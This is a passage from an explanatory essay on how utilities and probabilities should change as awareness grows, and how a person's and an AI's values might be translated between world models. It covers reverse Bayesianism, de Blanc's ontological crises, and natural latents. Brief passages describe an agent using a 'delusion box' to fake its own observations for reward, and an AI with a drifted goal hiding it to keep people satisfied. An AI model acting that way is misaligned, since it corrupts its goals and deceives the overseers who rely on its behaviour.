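This excludes some natural ways of assigning utilities. One of Dietrich's examples is an agent whose utility for an outcome is the outcome's position in a list from worst to best. Three outcomes get 1, 2 and 3. If the agent then recognises a new outcome between the worst and the middle one, the original three get 1, 3 and 4. The gap between the worst and the middle outcome used to equal the gap between the middle and the best, and is now twice as large. No positive affine transformation can change the ratio between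 these gaps.

### Why utilities cannot always stay fixed

Rescaling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, so with two contexts we can choose the scales so that every outcome they share has the same utility in both. Dietrich points out that this can fail with three contexts. If we rescale the second utility function to match the first wherever they overlap, and the third to match the second, the third may still not match the first.

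For example, an angler might prefer trout to carp, carp to perch, and perch to trout, each time thinking only of the two fish being compared. Any two of these contexts share just one outcome, and a suitable constant *b* can always make two utility functions agree on one outcome, so the angler obeys the utility rule. But no fixed utilities can represent all three preferences, because the preferences form a cycle. The axioms permit this cycle because the angler never considers all three fish together.

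Dietrich shows that fixed utilities exist if all the contexts share at least two outcomes. Two shared outcomes set the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer.

### What the rules leave open when an outcome splits

When the person at the river moves from "alive" and "dead" to the four cells of the common refinement, neither old outcome remains. The utility rule then places no restriction on the new utilities, as Dietrich notes of such cases. The probability rule places no restriction on the new probabilities if the person has also learned to distinguish settled silt from disturbed silt, because this splits both "wet summer" and "dry summer". A person who gave wet summers a probability of 0.7 could now give them 0.5 without breaking the rule.

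The rules constrain the person's new values more when some of the old outcomes remain. Suppose the person values a river with living fish at 10, a footpath at 8, a playground at 4 and a dead river at 0, and then splits only "living fish" into living fish in clear water and living fish in murky water. The playground must stay halfway between the dead river and the footpath, but the rules don't restrict the value of either new outcome. Even if the other three values stay the same, the person could value both new outcomes at 5. The person would then prefer the footpath to living fish in either kind of water, despite having preferred living fish to the footpath before the split.

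Dietrich describes a stricter, "classical" agent that avoids this because its utilities always obey Jeffrey's averaging rule. That rules out 5 and 5 but still leaves many other pairs open, so even the strictest version of the theory does not determine the missing utilities for the river. Dietrich also doubts that the classical agent is realistic, since an agent that could evaluate the finer outcomes would presumably have recognised them already.

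### New possibilities and old odds

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a forerunner of the probability rule. They construct states from acts and consequences, so that a state specifies what each available act would lead to. With two projects, dredging and a weir, and two consequences, living fish and dead fish, there are four states. A person might assign these probabilities:

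| Fish alive if dredged? | Fish alive with a weir? | Before | After a new consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| yes | no | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| no | yes | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| no | no | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| *five new states* | | – | 0.20 |

Suppose the person realises that a project might also make the river change course. Three possible consequences for each of two projects make nine states, five of them new. If the person gives the new states a total probability of 0.2, the probabilities of the old states must shrink in proportion, so their ratios remain 4 : 3 : 2 : 1. If the person later rules out a change of course, conditionalisation divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8 and restores the original numbers. This is why Karni and Vierø call their rule *reverse Bayesianism*.

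Karni and Vierø apply the same idea to new acts. If a contractor proposes the algae-killing chemical, each of the four original states splits in two, according to whether the fish would survive the chemical. The probabilities of the two parts of the first state must still add up to 0.4, but the person may divide it in any way. They do not derive the 0.2 for the new states either. They compare this to ordinary Bayesian theory, which does not determine an agent's initial probabilities.

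In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the new utility function extends the old one, because an axiom requires the agent to rank lotteries over old consequences as before. This is simpler than Dietrich's theory, but Karni and Vierø's agent discovers additional consequences and never splits an old one, whereas the person at the river has to split one. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) adapts the rule to an agent that encounters new kinds of object. It also mentions extensions by Karni and Vierø to agents who expect to make discoveries.

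People do not always keep the probability of an event constant when someone lists its parts. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, mention an experiment in which car mechanics' estimates of why a car wouldn't start depended on whether the list of causes mentioned the subcomponents of a part. In their model, an agent attaches a weight ν(*E*) to each event and, given a list of events E₁, …, Eₙ, assigns the probability

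P(Eᵢ) = ν(Eᵢ) / (ν(E₁) + … + ν(Eₙ)).

The weight of an event may differ from the sum of the weights of its parts. Suppose a person gives a weight of 1 to a fish surviving and 1 to it dying, which makes each 50% likely. If a report then lists death from disease and death from poison separately, and the person gives each a weight of 0.75, the probability of death rises to 1.5/2.5, or 60%, even though the report gave no evidence that death was more likely.

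Ahn and Ergin also discuss the mathematician d'Alembert, who thought the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin was two thirds. He listed three cases, "heads first", "tails then heads" and "two tails", and weighted them equally. Splitting the first case in two would have given the correct answer of three quarters. A modeller who weights the cells of the common refinement equally makes the same mistake, which is why dividing a cell by species changed the score for the river.

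In Ahn and Ergin's model, as in Dietrich's, the odds between two events stay the same if the agent redescribes only the other possibilities. Neither model requires a split event to keep its old probability. Dietrich imagines someone who thinks war between two countries is likely but, after considering each country separately, thinks neither would attack. That person obeys the rule about odds. Most people would still call this a mistake, so the rule is best understood as a minimum requirement.

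### Agents with different vocabularies

The people in these models usually learn more over time, so each set of categories refines or extends the last. The person and the AI don't fit this pattern, because each can describe something that the other can't. *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper 2009) allows for this by arranging separate state spaces in a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two spaces have a least expressive space above both and a most expressive space below both. Maps from each space to those below it remove the details that the lower spaces can't express.

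The four spaces in the river example form a lattice. The space with all four cells is at the top, and the space with the single cell "the project ended" is at the bottom. Between them are the person's space, with cells "alive" and "dead", and the AI's space, with cells "clear" and "murky". Neither of these is above the other. Each space has its own preference relation and, under axioms close to the usual ones, its own utilities and probabilities.

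The lattice also distinguishes being unaware of an event from thinking it impossible. Schipper imagines the buyer of a firm that may face a lawsuit. The first contract pays the buyer 80 if there is a lawsuit and 100 if there isn't. The second pays 100 either way, and the third pays 100 if there is a lawsuit and 80 if there isn't. A buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between the first two contracts but prefers the second to the third. A buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit expects 100 from every contract and is indifferent among all three.

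A modeller could test the river AI in the same way, using rewards that depend on the fish. If the AI were indifferent among all three contracts, that would suggest it does not distinguish living fish from dead ones, while if it preferred the second to the third, that would show that it does. However, Schipper warns that offering such contracts may make an agent aware of the event.

Every space in Schipper's lattice uses the same set of prizes, which is the theory's main limitation for our purposes. A fixed set suits an investor whose awareness varies but who always cares about money. But if the prizes are the fish and the water, the theory does not provide the values that the person and the AI lack.

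### Should an agent keep its old odds?

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that thinking of a new possibility often gives you reason to change the odds between old ones. This conflicts with reverse Bayesianism, which keeps those odds fixed and seems like common sense. In one of their cases, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, entering your best friend's house, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. This possibility, which you had not thought of, makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship between them.

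An agent can also split existing possibilities into finer ones. A filmgoer thinks tonight's foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy, then realises that its language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so easy language seems more likely, and the filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the language is easy, a 70% chance of a thriller if it is, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The probability of a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, up from 0.5.

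A defender could reply that the filmgoer reasoned badly at first, because a simple-minded owner was always a reason to expect a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer could not have drawn this conclusion before thinking of the difficulty of the language. A defender could also say that the filmgoer first becomes aware of the new possibility without changing the odds, and then revises them by ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, because no new evidence prompts the second step. They conclude that the old odds should stay the same only when the new possibilities are irrelevant to those odds. That seems right, although it leaves the agent to judge what is relevant.

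Dietrich's probability rule survives both cases because it covers only events whose states remain intact. The filmgoer splits every state, so the rule doesn't apply. The suggestion about the party splits "warm friendship", so the odds between friendship and an affair are free to change. Karni and Vierø's rule for new acts is more exposed, since it preserves the odds between states after they split. (Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in the limited setting for which Karni and Vierø designed it.)

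Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a deeper problem using two cases that look formally alike. In the first, you hear singing from the shower in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you think each is 50% likely to be the singer. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you also think it 50% likely that the singer is a tenant. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. In the second, you are about to toss a fair ten-pence coin and believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 50% each to heads, to tails and to the coin landing with a lion face up. Then you learn that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead.

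| | Singer | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Old probabilities | landlord 0.5; tenant (Bob) 0.5 | heads 0.5; tails (lion) 0.5 |
| New possibility | another tenant | Stonehenge |
| Odds that should stay equal | landlord and Bob | heads and tails |
| Example of new probabilities | landlord 0.4; Bob 0.4; other tenant 0.2 | heads 0.5; lion 0.4; Stonehenge 0.1 |

If you kept all the old odds, Bob would remain as likely as "a tenant", which would leave no probability for any other tenant. So some odds must change, but you cannot work out which from your old probabilities, because they were the same in both cases. Mahtani concludes that no purely formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism will give the right answer in both.

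In Dietrich's terms, the cases differ in what the old category included. "Tails" always covered Stonehenge coins, but "Bob" never covered the other tenant. In the river example, if "alive" covered living fish in any water, learning about murky water splits that outcome, and its value doesn't carry over to either half. If the person had only ever imagined fish in a clear stream, "alive" really meant "alive, clear". That outcome must keep its position relative to the footpath and the playground, while "alive, murky" is a new outcome. A survey would have recorded 10 for "alive" in both cases.

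Mahtani thinks the missing information lies in attitudes that people hold unconsciously. Suppose the singer in the shower shouts something that reveals there is another tenant. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal accommodation would be mildly surprised, but an old friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. Neither had consciously considered another tenant, so their different reactions suggest that they already had different attitudes to the possibility. A person who has never thought about murky water may likewise already be disposed to dislike it, and careful questions could uncover that disposition. Mahtani does not extend this explanation to radically new concepts, so it may not apply to an AI that has never represented fish.

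de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism, in which the set of all possibilities is fixed and agents revise their probabilities by conditionalisation. De Canson's example is someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. This person may realise that it could be a hardback or a paperback, or that the poems could be in verse or prose. Both realisations split possibilities that the person already recognised. But the person may also realise that the book could contain short stories, which seems to add something new.

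An orthodox Bayesian who wants to treat short stories as a split too must suppose that the person already gave some probability to "something else". Philosophers call this a *catch-all* proposition, and many reject it because there seems to be no rational way to assign it a probability. De Canson argues that this is not a good reason to reject catch-alls, and defends a *refinement view* on which all growth in awareness consists in getting better at telling apart possibilities within a fixed space.

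Steele and Stefánsson object that an agent could understand "everything I haven't thought of" only by grasping some universal set of possibilities, including ones it cannot describe. They concede that this objection may prove too much, since people have opinions about many things they can't describe precisely. They still object that a model of an agent's own perspective should not assume that the agent must entertain such a catch-all.

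The refinement view is attractive for comparing two agents because it places both agents' categories within one space of possibilities. Any outcome that only the AI recognises then falls within the person's existing categories or within "something else". But de Canson distinguishes the question of how to represent growing awareness from that of how to revise probabilities when awareness grows. A fixed space of possibilities answers the first question, but the person still has to decide how much to value each new part of "something else".

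### From one agent to two

Dietrich's mathematics does not require the contexts to be different times, so we could treat the person as one context and the AI as another. Axioms 1, 3 and 5 would still be reasonable demands on each agent separately, but the axioms that connect contexts would not be reasonable demands on the two together. Axiom 2 would require them to rank alike all the acts that both can conceive, and axiom 6 would require the same for all shared outcomes. The angler who wants the fish to live and the angler who considers them a pest rank some shared outcomes differently, yet neither is irrational. The connecting axioms make more sense for a single agent, which has earlier preferences of its own to preserve, than for two agents with no earlier shared preference.

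The utility rule becomes a test of agreement when we apply it to two agents. It is the exact test for a shared list, restricted to the outcomes both agents share. The river pair shares no outcomes, so it passes automatically, much as it received a perfect score on Kierans and colleagues' measure of misalignment. Three agents can also pass in every pairing and still have no common utility function. The angler's cycle of trout, carp and perch shows this if we give each of the three preferences to a different agent.

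The chance rule probably carries over best to two agents, since a person and an AI can both accept that a fair coin lands heads half the time. A modeller could then use the same lotteries to measure each agent's utilities. Schipper's lattice also carries over, and in one respect it is easier to apply to two agents than to one. A single person tested in both of the river's middle spaces would have to forget about the fish before considering the water. Two agents can be tested without either forgetting anything, but a difference in their choices could then come from their values as well as from their awareness.

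Under the rules, each agent's old utilities do constrain its own new ones when it moves to the common refinement. In the river example these constraints rule nothing out, so both agents must form new values for all four cells. If the AI learns about fish from the person and adopts the person's values for them, the two will agree about fish because of that teaching, not because the AI's earlier preference for clear water implied that they would.

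An AI that replaces its entire model of the world is in the same position, because none of its old outcomes remain for the utility rule to preserve. De Blanc's method for such cases starts instead from a map between the states of the old and new models.

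## Translating a utility function from one world model to another

An agent that models the world with classical physics might aim to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. Peter de Blanc used this example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) to introduce the *ontological crisis*, in which an agent changes its model of the world and its goal stops being well defined. People have such crises too. *Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose religious motives then stop making sense.

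De Blanc's function φ maps the states of the new model to those of the old one, and each new state gets the utility of the old states it corresponds to. Before switching the agent on, a programmer could write a utility function for one easily understood model and translate it to every other model the agent might adopt.

### Models with hidden states

De Blanc works with *finite-state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensation, with probabilities that depend on the new state. Each action *x* has a *transition matrix* Tˣ, with one column for each current state, listing the probability of every next state. An *output matrix* A lists the probability of every sensation in each state.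 The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

The map φ is probabilistic. If the new state *y* corresponds to the old state *x* with probability φ(*x* | *y*), the translated utility function is

(U∘φ)(*y*) = Σₓ φ(*x* | *y*) · U(*x*)

De Blanc requires three things of φ:

1. It depends only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states are irrelevant.
2. If the models are *isomorphic*, meaning identical except for those names, φ pairs each state with its counterpart.
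3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ is nearly such a pairing.

The third requirement matters most. De Blanc expects it to be useful because both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

### Scoring a map

To measure how close φ comes to an isomorphism, de Blanc adds a second map, from the old states to the new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. The first of the two ideas combined in the score is *bisimulation*, which in computer science means that each of two systems can simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The product φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should therefore be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ to T₀ˣ. The models should also predict the same sensations,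 so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

The second idea, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how badly a probability distribution *q* approximates a true distribution *p*:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *pᵢ* · log(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

It is 0 when the two are the same. If something is certain under *p* and *q* gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 1% it is 4.6, and at zero it is infinite. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps minimises

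Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(De Blanc's own formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensory terms, but these matrices have incompatible sizes. The terms above follow his description in words.)

A commenter on a 2011 forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, asks why de Blanc chose this divergence, which isn't symmetric. The total is symmetric, since swapping the models along with their maps leaves it unchanged. But within each term, a map is penalised far more for nearly ruling out what actually happens than for spreading its probability over several outcomes, so blurred maps tend to score better than sharp ones that are sometimes wrong. Another commenter thinks any specific algorithm is premature while the philosophical problems remain unsolved. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes others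 will improve on it.

### Four squares become five

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. No map can make the two models match exactly, because getting from the left end to the right end takes three moves in the old model and four in the new one.

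De Blanc searched for good maps by *hill climbing*, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. The best result of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

and this φ⁻¹:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
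|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent in de Blanc's example wants to stand at the right end, so its utilities in the old model are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Applying φ gives the right end in the new model a utility of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect.

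Now suppose the agent wanted to stand on the second square from the left. Its old utilities are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and its new utilities are 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The agent never valued any square at about a half, but this value can change what it does. For example, it will stay on the middle square if a move to the second square has only a 40% chance of success and failure would leave it somewhere worthless.

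The 0.503 is a probability, as if the agent were unsure which of the old squares it was standing on. But the agent knows exactly where it is, on the third square of five. What is unsettled is whether that square counts as "the second square" for the purposes of its goal, and the method converts this question of meaning into a number. (The extra 0.003 has no significance. The map's mirror image, with left and right exchanged throughout, has the same score.)

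The method also chooses φ without using the utilities. An agent that wants to be as far right as possible might value the four squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its new utilities are 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, so a step into or out of the middle square is worth half as much as a step at either end. A designer might well prefer five evenly spaced values, but the objective does not favour them.

De Blanc observes that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the starting point, which is roughly true for the old model but not for the new one. The entry printed as 0.137 in φφ⁻¹ must be a mistake, because it would make its column add up to 1.136. Multiplying the two matrices gives 0.001. With that correction, the ends of the old model return to themselves with certainty and the two inner squares with probabilities of 0.851 and 0.855. In the new model, the middle square returns to itself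 with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise nearly always ends up as one of its neighbours. Predictions also become less accurate. If the agent moves right from the middle square, the route through the old model gives a probability of 0.36 to the correct square and 0.50 to the right end.

### Where the method fails

States that play the same role cannot be told apart by structure alone. Suppose a sealed box contains either a ruby or an emerald. The agent can leave the stone there or swap it for the other, but it can never look inside. If both models describe this box, a map that pairs ruby with ruby and a map that pairs ruby with emerald both get perfect scores. An agent that wants the ruby in the box and is 90% sure it is already there will leave it under one map and swap it under the other. The names of the states would show which map is right, but de Blanc's first requirement rules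 out using them.

Mapping each state to the other model and back doesn't reveal the error, because two maps that both swap the stones return every state to itself. *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning* (2022), which learns maps between the states and actions of two agents, notes that this kind of check can miss consistent mistakes. To address this, it adds data that loosely pairs the two agents' states or actions, which provides information that the structure lacks.

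Hill climbing can also introduce error because it can stop at a local optimum, a map that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. De Blanc found several such maps. Even for a corridor, ten runs may not have found the best map, and a different map may give the agent a different goal.

Both models must also use the same actions and sensations. De Blanc treats these as fixed by the agent's body, and leaves replaced sensors, time steps of different sizes and continuous models to others. Later work in reinforcement learning has relaxed this assumption. *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (2020) learns maps for both observations and actions, so that a policy from one environment can run in another. *Cross Domain Policy Transfer with Effect Cycle-Consistency* (2024) learns maps in both directions from unpaired data, and warns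 that errors grow over longer horizons. According to *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* (2026), such methods assume that the two domains are sufficiently similar and lack performance guarantees, while its own method provides them. But all of these methods transfer the ability to perform a task, and a robot's success at that task in a new environment doesn't show that a translated utility function would keep its original meaning.

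Size is the most obvious practical limit, and de Blanc says the method is intractable for large models. A model with twenty yes-or-no variables has about a million states, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, speed up a related calculation, the *bisimulation distance* between states *x* and *y* of two different models without actions:

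d(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *γ*) · |r(*x*) − r(*y*)| + *γ* · min Σ *p*(*x′*, *y′*) · d(*x′*, *y′*)

Here *r* is a numerical label such as a reward, *γ* is a discount factor, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing the two models' next states that respect their transition probabilities. Two states are close if their labels are similar now and their successors stay close. Calo and colleagues' algorithm is significantly faster than earlier ones, but it still must process every pair of states.

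### Goals defined over percepts

An agent can avoid ontological crises if its utility depends only on its *percepts*, meaning what its sensors take in, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same however the agent's model changes. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an example. It maximises the numbers arriving through a reward channel. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories of actions and percepts, and prove that a best policy always exists. Continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference. Without it there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step *t* gives a utility of 1 − 1/*t*, waiting one more step is always better.

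De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world, and percepts are only a proxy for them. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, presents an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that shows the danger of relying on percepts. They imagine a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. If the box exists, using it earns the maximum reward of 1, while acting without it earns an average of *r* < 1. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability *P*, its expected reward is at least *P* if it uses the box and at most *rP* + (1 − *P*) if it doesn't. When *r* is 0.8, using the box is the better choice once *P* exceeds about 0.83, and exploring can raise *P* above that.

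Hibbard's remedy is for the agent first to infer a model of its environment and then to compute utility from the model's hidden states:

u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) · u_q(*h*, *z*)

where *h* is the history of actions and observations, *q* is the most probable model and *z* is a history of the model's hidden states. An agent that cares about hidden states has no reason to fool its own sensors. But its designer doesn't know in advance what *q* will look like, and so has to describe the important objects in words, pictures or measurements and rely on the agent to find structures in its model that match. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The problem of translation then comes back as a problem of matching, although Hibbard expects the approach to work for agents that people design for the physical world.

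### Agents that never change their ontology

De Blanc's agent replaces one model with another, which an agent cannot do if its beliefs and utility function are both restricted to a single ontology. *Ontology identification*, an online article on AI alignment, describes an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic that tries to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. It can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms, so when experiments reveal quantum effects, it cannot adopt quantum physics. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam.

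AIXI-atomic's utility function remains well defined throughout, but it now concerns carbon in the imagined universe that contains the computer. This is a problem for the designers, though not for the agent, because the agent no longer values the diamonds they wanted.

People would presumably decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and keep making diamonds. *Ontology identification* calls this step *utility rebinding* and says nobody has a formula for it. The step can also require a value judgement. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so the agent would have to decide whether diamonds made of it count. Asking the programmers would help, provided the agent can still identify them in its new model. An AI would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics, because finding a more efficient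 way to represent diamonds would be enough to cause it.

According to LessWrong's page, a failed translation could leave an AI unable to comprehend the world, so that it poses no threat, or could cause changes that go unnoticed until they do harm. A larger error isn't necessarily more dangerous. People might notice if an AI's goal became bizarre, but a goal that resembled the original with a little noise added would pass most tests. For instance, the agent that wants the second square goes there whenever it easily can, and its new liking for the middle square appears only when it can't. Even a bizarre goal could stay hidden, though, since a capable AI would have reasons to keep people satisfied whatever it wanted.

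### Comparing a person and an AI

The two models can also belong to different agents. An AI could try to infer a person's model of the world, and their utility function over it, from their behaviour. It could then look for plans that lead to good outcomes according to the person's model. This uses the AI's ability to search but not its better predictions. Alternatively, the AI could use a map φ from its own states to the person's and plan with U∘φ. This uses everything the AI knows, but a search for the highest-valued plan will tend to find states that U∘φ overvalues, so φ has to be reliable even in very unusual situations.

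An AI that skips the person's model and assumes that the person already thinks in the AI's categories can misread what the person wants. Suppose a person who believes that fish always thrive in clear water pours in the algae-killing chemical. A system that assumed this person could foresee all four combinations of fish and water would wrongly conclude that the person wanted dead fish in clear water.

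To compare two agents, a modeller can translate one agent's utilities into the other's model and then apply the exact test or the correlation, but the translation can make agents with different preferences appear to agree. In the river example, suppose both agents recognise two actions, waiting and dredging, and share a single gauge that always gives the same reading. Waiting changes nothing, while dredging leaves the fish dead in the person's model and the water murky in the AI's. The two models are isomorphic, and de Blanc's second requirement pairs "clear" with "alive". The translated utilities are 10 for clear water and 0 for murky water, so the exact test shows complete agreement between a person who cares only about fish and an AI that cares only about water.

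If we add the chemical to the list of actions, the fish end up dead in one model and the water ends up clear in the other, so no one-to-one pairing fits all three actions. De Blanc's reason for expecting the models to be similar fails here, because the agents model different aspects of the same river.

The result can also depend on the direction of translation. Suppose one agent uses the four-square model and values both inner squares at 1 and the ends at 0. Another uses the five-square model and values only the middle square. Translating the second agent's utilities into the four-square model with φ⁻¹ gives 0, 0.270, 0.283 and 0. With equal weights, their correlation with the first agent's utilities is 0.999. Translating the first agent's utilities into the five-square model with φ gives 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0 after rounding, and their correlation with the second agent's utilities is only 0.41.

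The four-square model has no middle square, so translating into it hides the fact that the second agent considers the neighbouring squares worthless. Translating in the other direction requires φ to assign the middle square a value on behalf of an agent that has never considered it. If the second agent is choosing where to stand, 0.41 is probably the better guide, because that agent's model contains the distinction that affects its choices. A large gap between the two scores is a sign that a translation has lost something. De Blanc's method searches for the best map between any two models, even if that map is poor. Conditions that guarantee a good translation have to come from elsewhere, such as the theory of natural latents.

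## When one agent's concepts can be expressed in another's

People mostly care about things they can't observe directly. The person at the river wants the fish to be alive, but sees only ripples, anglers' catches and the odd dead fish, and infers the rest. An *observable* is a variable whose value an agent can perceive directly. A *latent variable* is one that an agent doesn't observe but includes in its model to help explain what it does observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables in people's models of the world. The problem is to find what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model.

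### Valuing what you cannot see

Some latent variables don't correspond to anything real. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and an AI couldn't satisfy that wish by making the person believe they are happy, because the wish is about the ghosts. Other latent variables probably correspond to something real, but the person will never learn their values, as when someone hopes that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily. People even value things they never think about, such as the happiness of strangers. Wentworth compares a person's model to a program that calculates a quantity only when something else requires it.

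This makes values hard to learn from people's judgements. Suppose an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a remote country, but the person notices only if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. It could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but the person may be unable to foresee their consequences. Some actions may not fit into the person's model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

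The AI also can't simply plan with its own model, because the variables the person cares about may be undefined there. A reviewer of Wentworth's post points out that this is very similar to de Blanc's problem, and suggests giving the person a loose, permanent model that leaves many details open. Every hypothesis the person might adopt then includes a map *ι* from its own states to those of the loose model, so the value of a state *s* is always r(*ι*(*s*)), where r assigns values to the loose model's states. The person therefore never has an ontological crisis. But the person can't adopt a hypothesis that doesn't fit the loose model, and an AI would have to adopt the person's hypotheses along with the person's values.

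### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell's theory of *natural latents* gives conditions under which one agent's latent variable must have a counterpart in another agent's model. The theory assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about some observables, but they may explain them differently. For example, *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a list of numbers that one agent models as rolls of a biased die and another models with a large neural network.

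The agents divide the observables into two or more parts. At the river, the parts could be two samples, X₁ from near the weir and X₂ from a mile downstream. Suppose each sample shows whether the river's fish are alive and whether its water is clear, along with local details such as the number of leaves. A latent variable L satisfies *mediation* if the parts are independent once L is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L)

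L satisfies *redundancy* if each part is enough to determine it, so that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which you can tell from any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

"Fish alive or dead" satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because someone who knows that the fish are alive can still use one sample to predict how clear the other will be. If the local details at the two sites are unrelated, the natural latent is the combination of both facts. Its four values, such as "alive and clear" and "alive and murky", are the cells of the common refinement. Here they follow from what the samples have in common rather than from the two agents' categories.

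### The translation theorem

The central theorem is that any latent variable satisfying mediation determines any latent variable satisfying redundancy. Suppose M satisfies mediation and L satisfies redundancy. Given any value of M, the two parts X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both are equal to L, so L is independent of itself given M. That is possible only if L has a single possible value, because otherwise learning L would change the probabilities of its values. Each value of M therefore allows only one value of L, so L is a function of M.

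Now let L belong to the person and M to the AI, and suppose that both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the person can be certain that L is a function of M, whatever M the AI uses, if and only if L is a natural latent. The "if" direction follows from the central theorem. For the "only if" direction, they observe that the AI might use X₁ itself as its latent variable. This satisfies mediation because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ from being told X₁ again. For the guarantee to hold in this case, L must be a function of X₁. The AI might also use X₂, so L must be a function of X₂ as well. These two requirements together are redundancy.

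Two natural latents over the same parts therefore always determine each other. The "if" direction holds under weaker assumptions than the theorem's, since the proof never used the assumption that L mediates. Even if the person thinks only about fish and ignores the water, "fish alive" will still be a function of any latent variable the AI uses to fully explain what the two samples have in common.

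The AI that distinguishes only clear from murky water doesn't have such a latent variable. After it learns that the water is clear, live fish in one sample still make live fish in the other more likely. An approximate version of the theorem measures how much this matters. *Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 and a certain outcome has 0. If I(X₁; X₂ | M) is the information that the two parts still share once M is known, then

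H(L | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(L | X₁) + H(L | X₂)

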